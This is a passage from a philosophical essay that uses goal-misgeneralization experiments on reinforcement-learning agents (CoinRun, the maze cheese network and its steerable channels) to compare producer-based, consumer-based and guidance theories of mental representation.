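Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent was heading for by making the end wall permeable. The agent went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it reached it. This counts against the wall as the focus of its action, since an agent trying to reach the wall would presumably stop there. But the agent had never needed to stop itself, because the game stopped it whenever it touched the coin, so the test can't show what would have satisfied it.

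The critic, a network that estimates future reward and helps to adjust the policy during training, gave a different result. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. In the levels with a permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall, which it then ran through. If the critic's estimates have the function of matching future reward, a high estimate beside a wall with no coin is false. On the guidance theory, the estimates are hard to count as representations once training is over, because the policy no longer uses them.

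A closer match for the bookcase comes from another of their games, in which the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Only chests earned points, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful instead, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. That could be poor judgement based on accurate states. But the game also displays pictures of collected keys in a corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach them. If some internal state of the agent responded to the pictures and steered it towards them, that state correctly registered a key-shaped pattern on a producer-based account, but was false on a consumer-based account, because approaching such patterns had helped the agent only when there was a key to pick up. The agent's persistence suggests that it wasn't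 checking whether it had picked anything up, so a guidance theorist would probably agree with the producer-based account.

An agent's training history can also fail to determine what it represents. In one maze game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to get there. The agent evidently responded to colour more than shape, which gives a producer-based theorist some basis for assigning content. But the earlier rewards don't determine whether the gem or the red line counts as the same sort of thing as the yellow line. A consumer-based theorist would have to appeal to what the designers intended or leave the content indeterminate.

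### The cheese in the maze

None of these tests looked for a state like U inside the policy. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looked for one in a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares in the top right corner. After training, when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

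Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes diverged. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance mattered even after they controlled for path length, which suggests that seeing the cheese nearby made the network more likely to move towards it.

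Halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. By looking at them, the researchers picked out 11 that were active where the cheese was. They replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

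Setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value could send the network to the corresponding part of the maze while it ignored the real cheese, but this control was partial. Averaged over all target squares in 13 × 13 mazes, the typical probability of each correct step was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. At 0.647 a step, the chance of following a ten-step path exactly is about 1%. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were harder to steer the network to. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

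The case for a representation is much better here than in CoinRun. The cheese moved around within its corner during training, so the channels could vary with its position, and following them led to reward. They kept tracking the cheese when it appeared in parts of the maze where it had never been before. This changes the diagnosis of the network's failures, because an agent can pursue the wrong goal without misrepresenting anything. When the network walked past the cheese to the corner, the channels may well have represented the cheese's location correctly while something else determined the route.

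On both consumer-based and producer-based accounts, the edited activation falsely represents cheese where there was none, because training favoured activity there in response to cheese. A guidance theorist can agree if the network uses these channels to get to cheese. The experiment doesn't quite establish this. It shows that the channels steer the network, but the edit stayed in place whatever the network saw, so we can't tell what would count as arrival for the network. To separate the consumer-based and producer-based accounts, we could put a picture of cheese in the maze and give no reward for reaching it. The channels would probably respond, and their activity would be true on a producer-based account and false on a consumer-based one.

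### What an experimenter could measure

Engineers could settle much about the dock robot with evidence that biologists lack for the frog. They could try the red bulb on copies of the network saved during training to see what U responded to while training was shaping it, which is the evidence a producer-based theorist needs. A consumer-based theorist needs to know which left turns earned a point and where the dock was each time, and the training records show both.

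To apply the guidance theory, the engineers have to interfere with the robot while it acts. They can move the lamp as the robot approaches to see whether it corrects its course. They can cut the current but leave the light on to see whether the robot stays. They can also supply current where there is no light to see whether current alone makes it stop. If the robot stops only for current, it is monitoring docking.

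Behaviour in new situations also helps to identify a goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest comparing reward functions R by how well each predicts a path τ that the agent took:

p(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) p(R)

Suppose "reach the lamp" and "reach the dock" start out equally likely. Both predict the robot's path in the training room equally well, so each stays at 50%. If the path to the bookcase has a probability of 0.9 under "reach the lamp" and 0.01 under "reach the dock", the probability of "reach the lamp" rises to 99%. The full definition also requires checking whether any goal predicts the path better than treating the agent as a mere device does. This makes Demski's structural reading more precise and, like that reading, would give the same result for a robot with lucky weights. However, it identifies the goal that best predicts the robot's behavior, so a consumer-based theorist can accept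 the 99% and still hold that U was false about the dock.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents trained to pursue one goal object, or two in successive stages. It examines how an agent's training history and known behaviour can be used to predict what it will do in unfamiliar settings. If such predictions work, Anderson has as much reason as Millikan to study training histories.

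None of this would settle the dispute over the robot with lucky weights. If it had been beside the trained robot on the evening of the bookcase, engineers who knew every weight, every activation and the full history of both machines would have predicted the same drive to the bookcase for each. A consumer-based theorist would say that the trained robot's U was false and that the lucky robot's U was neither true nor false. Anderson would give the same verdict on both. The theorist and Anderson agree on the prediction. They also agree that the trained robot's past explains why it has a state so well suited to finding a dock, and that there is no such explanation for the lucky robot, but disagree about whether this has anything to do with what U means.
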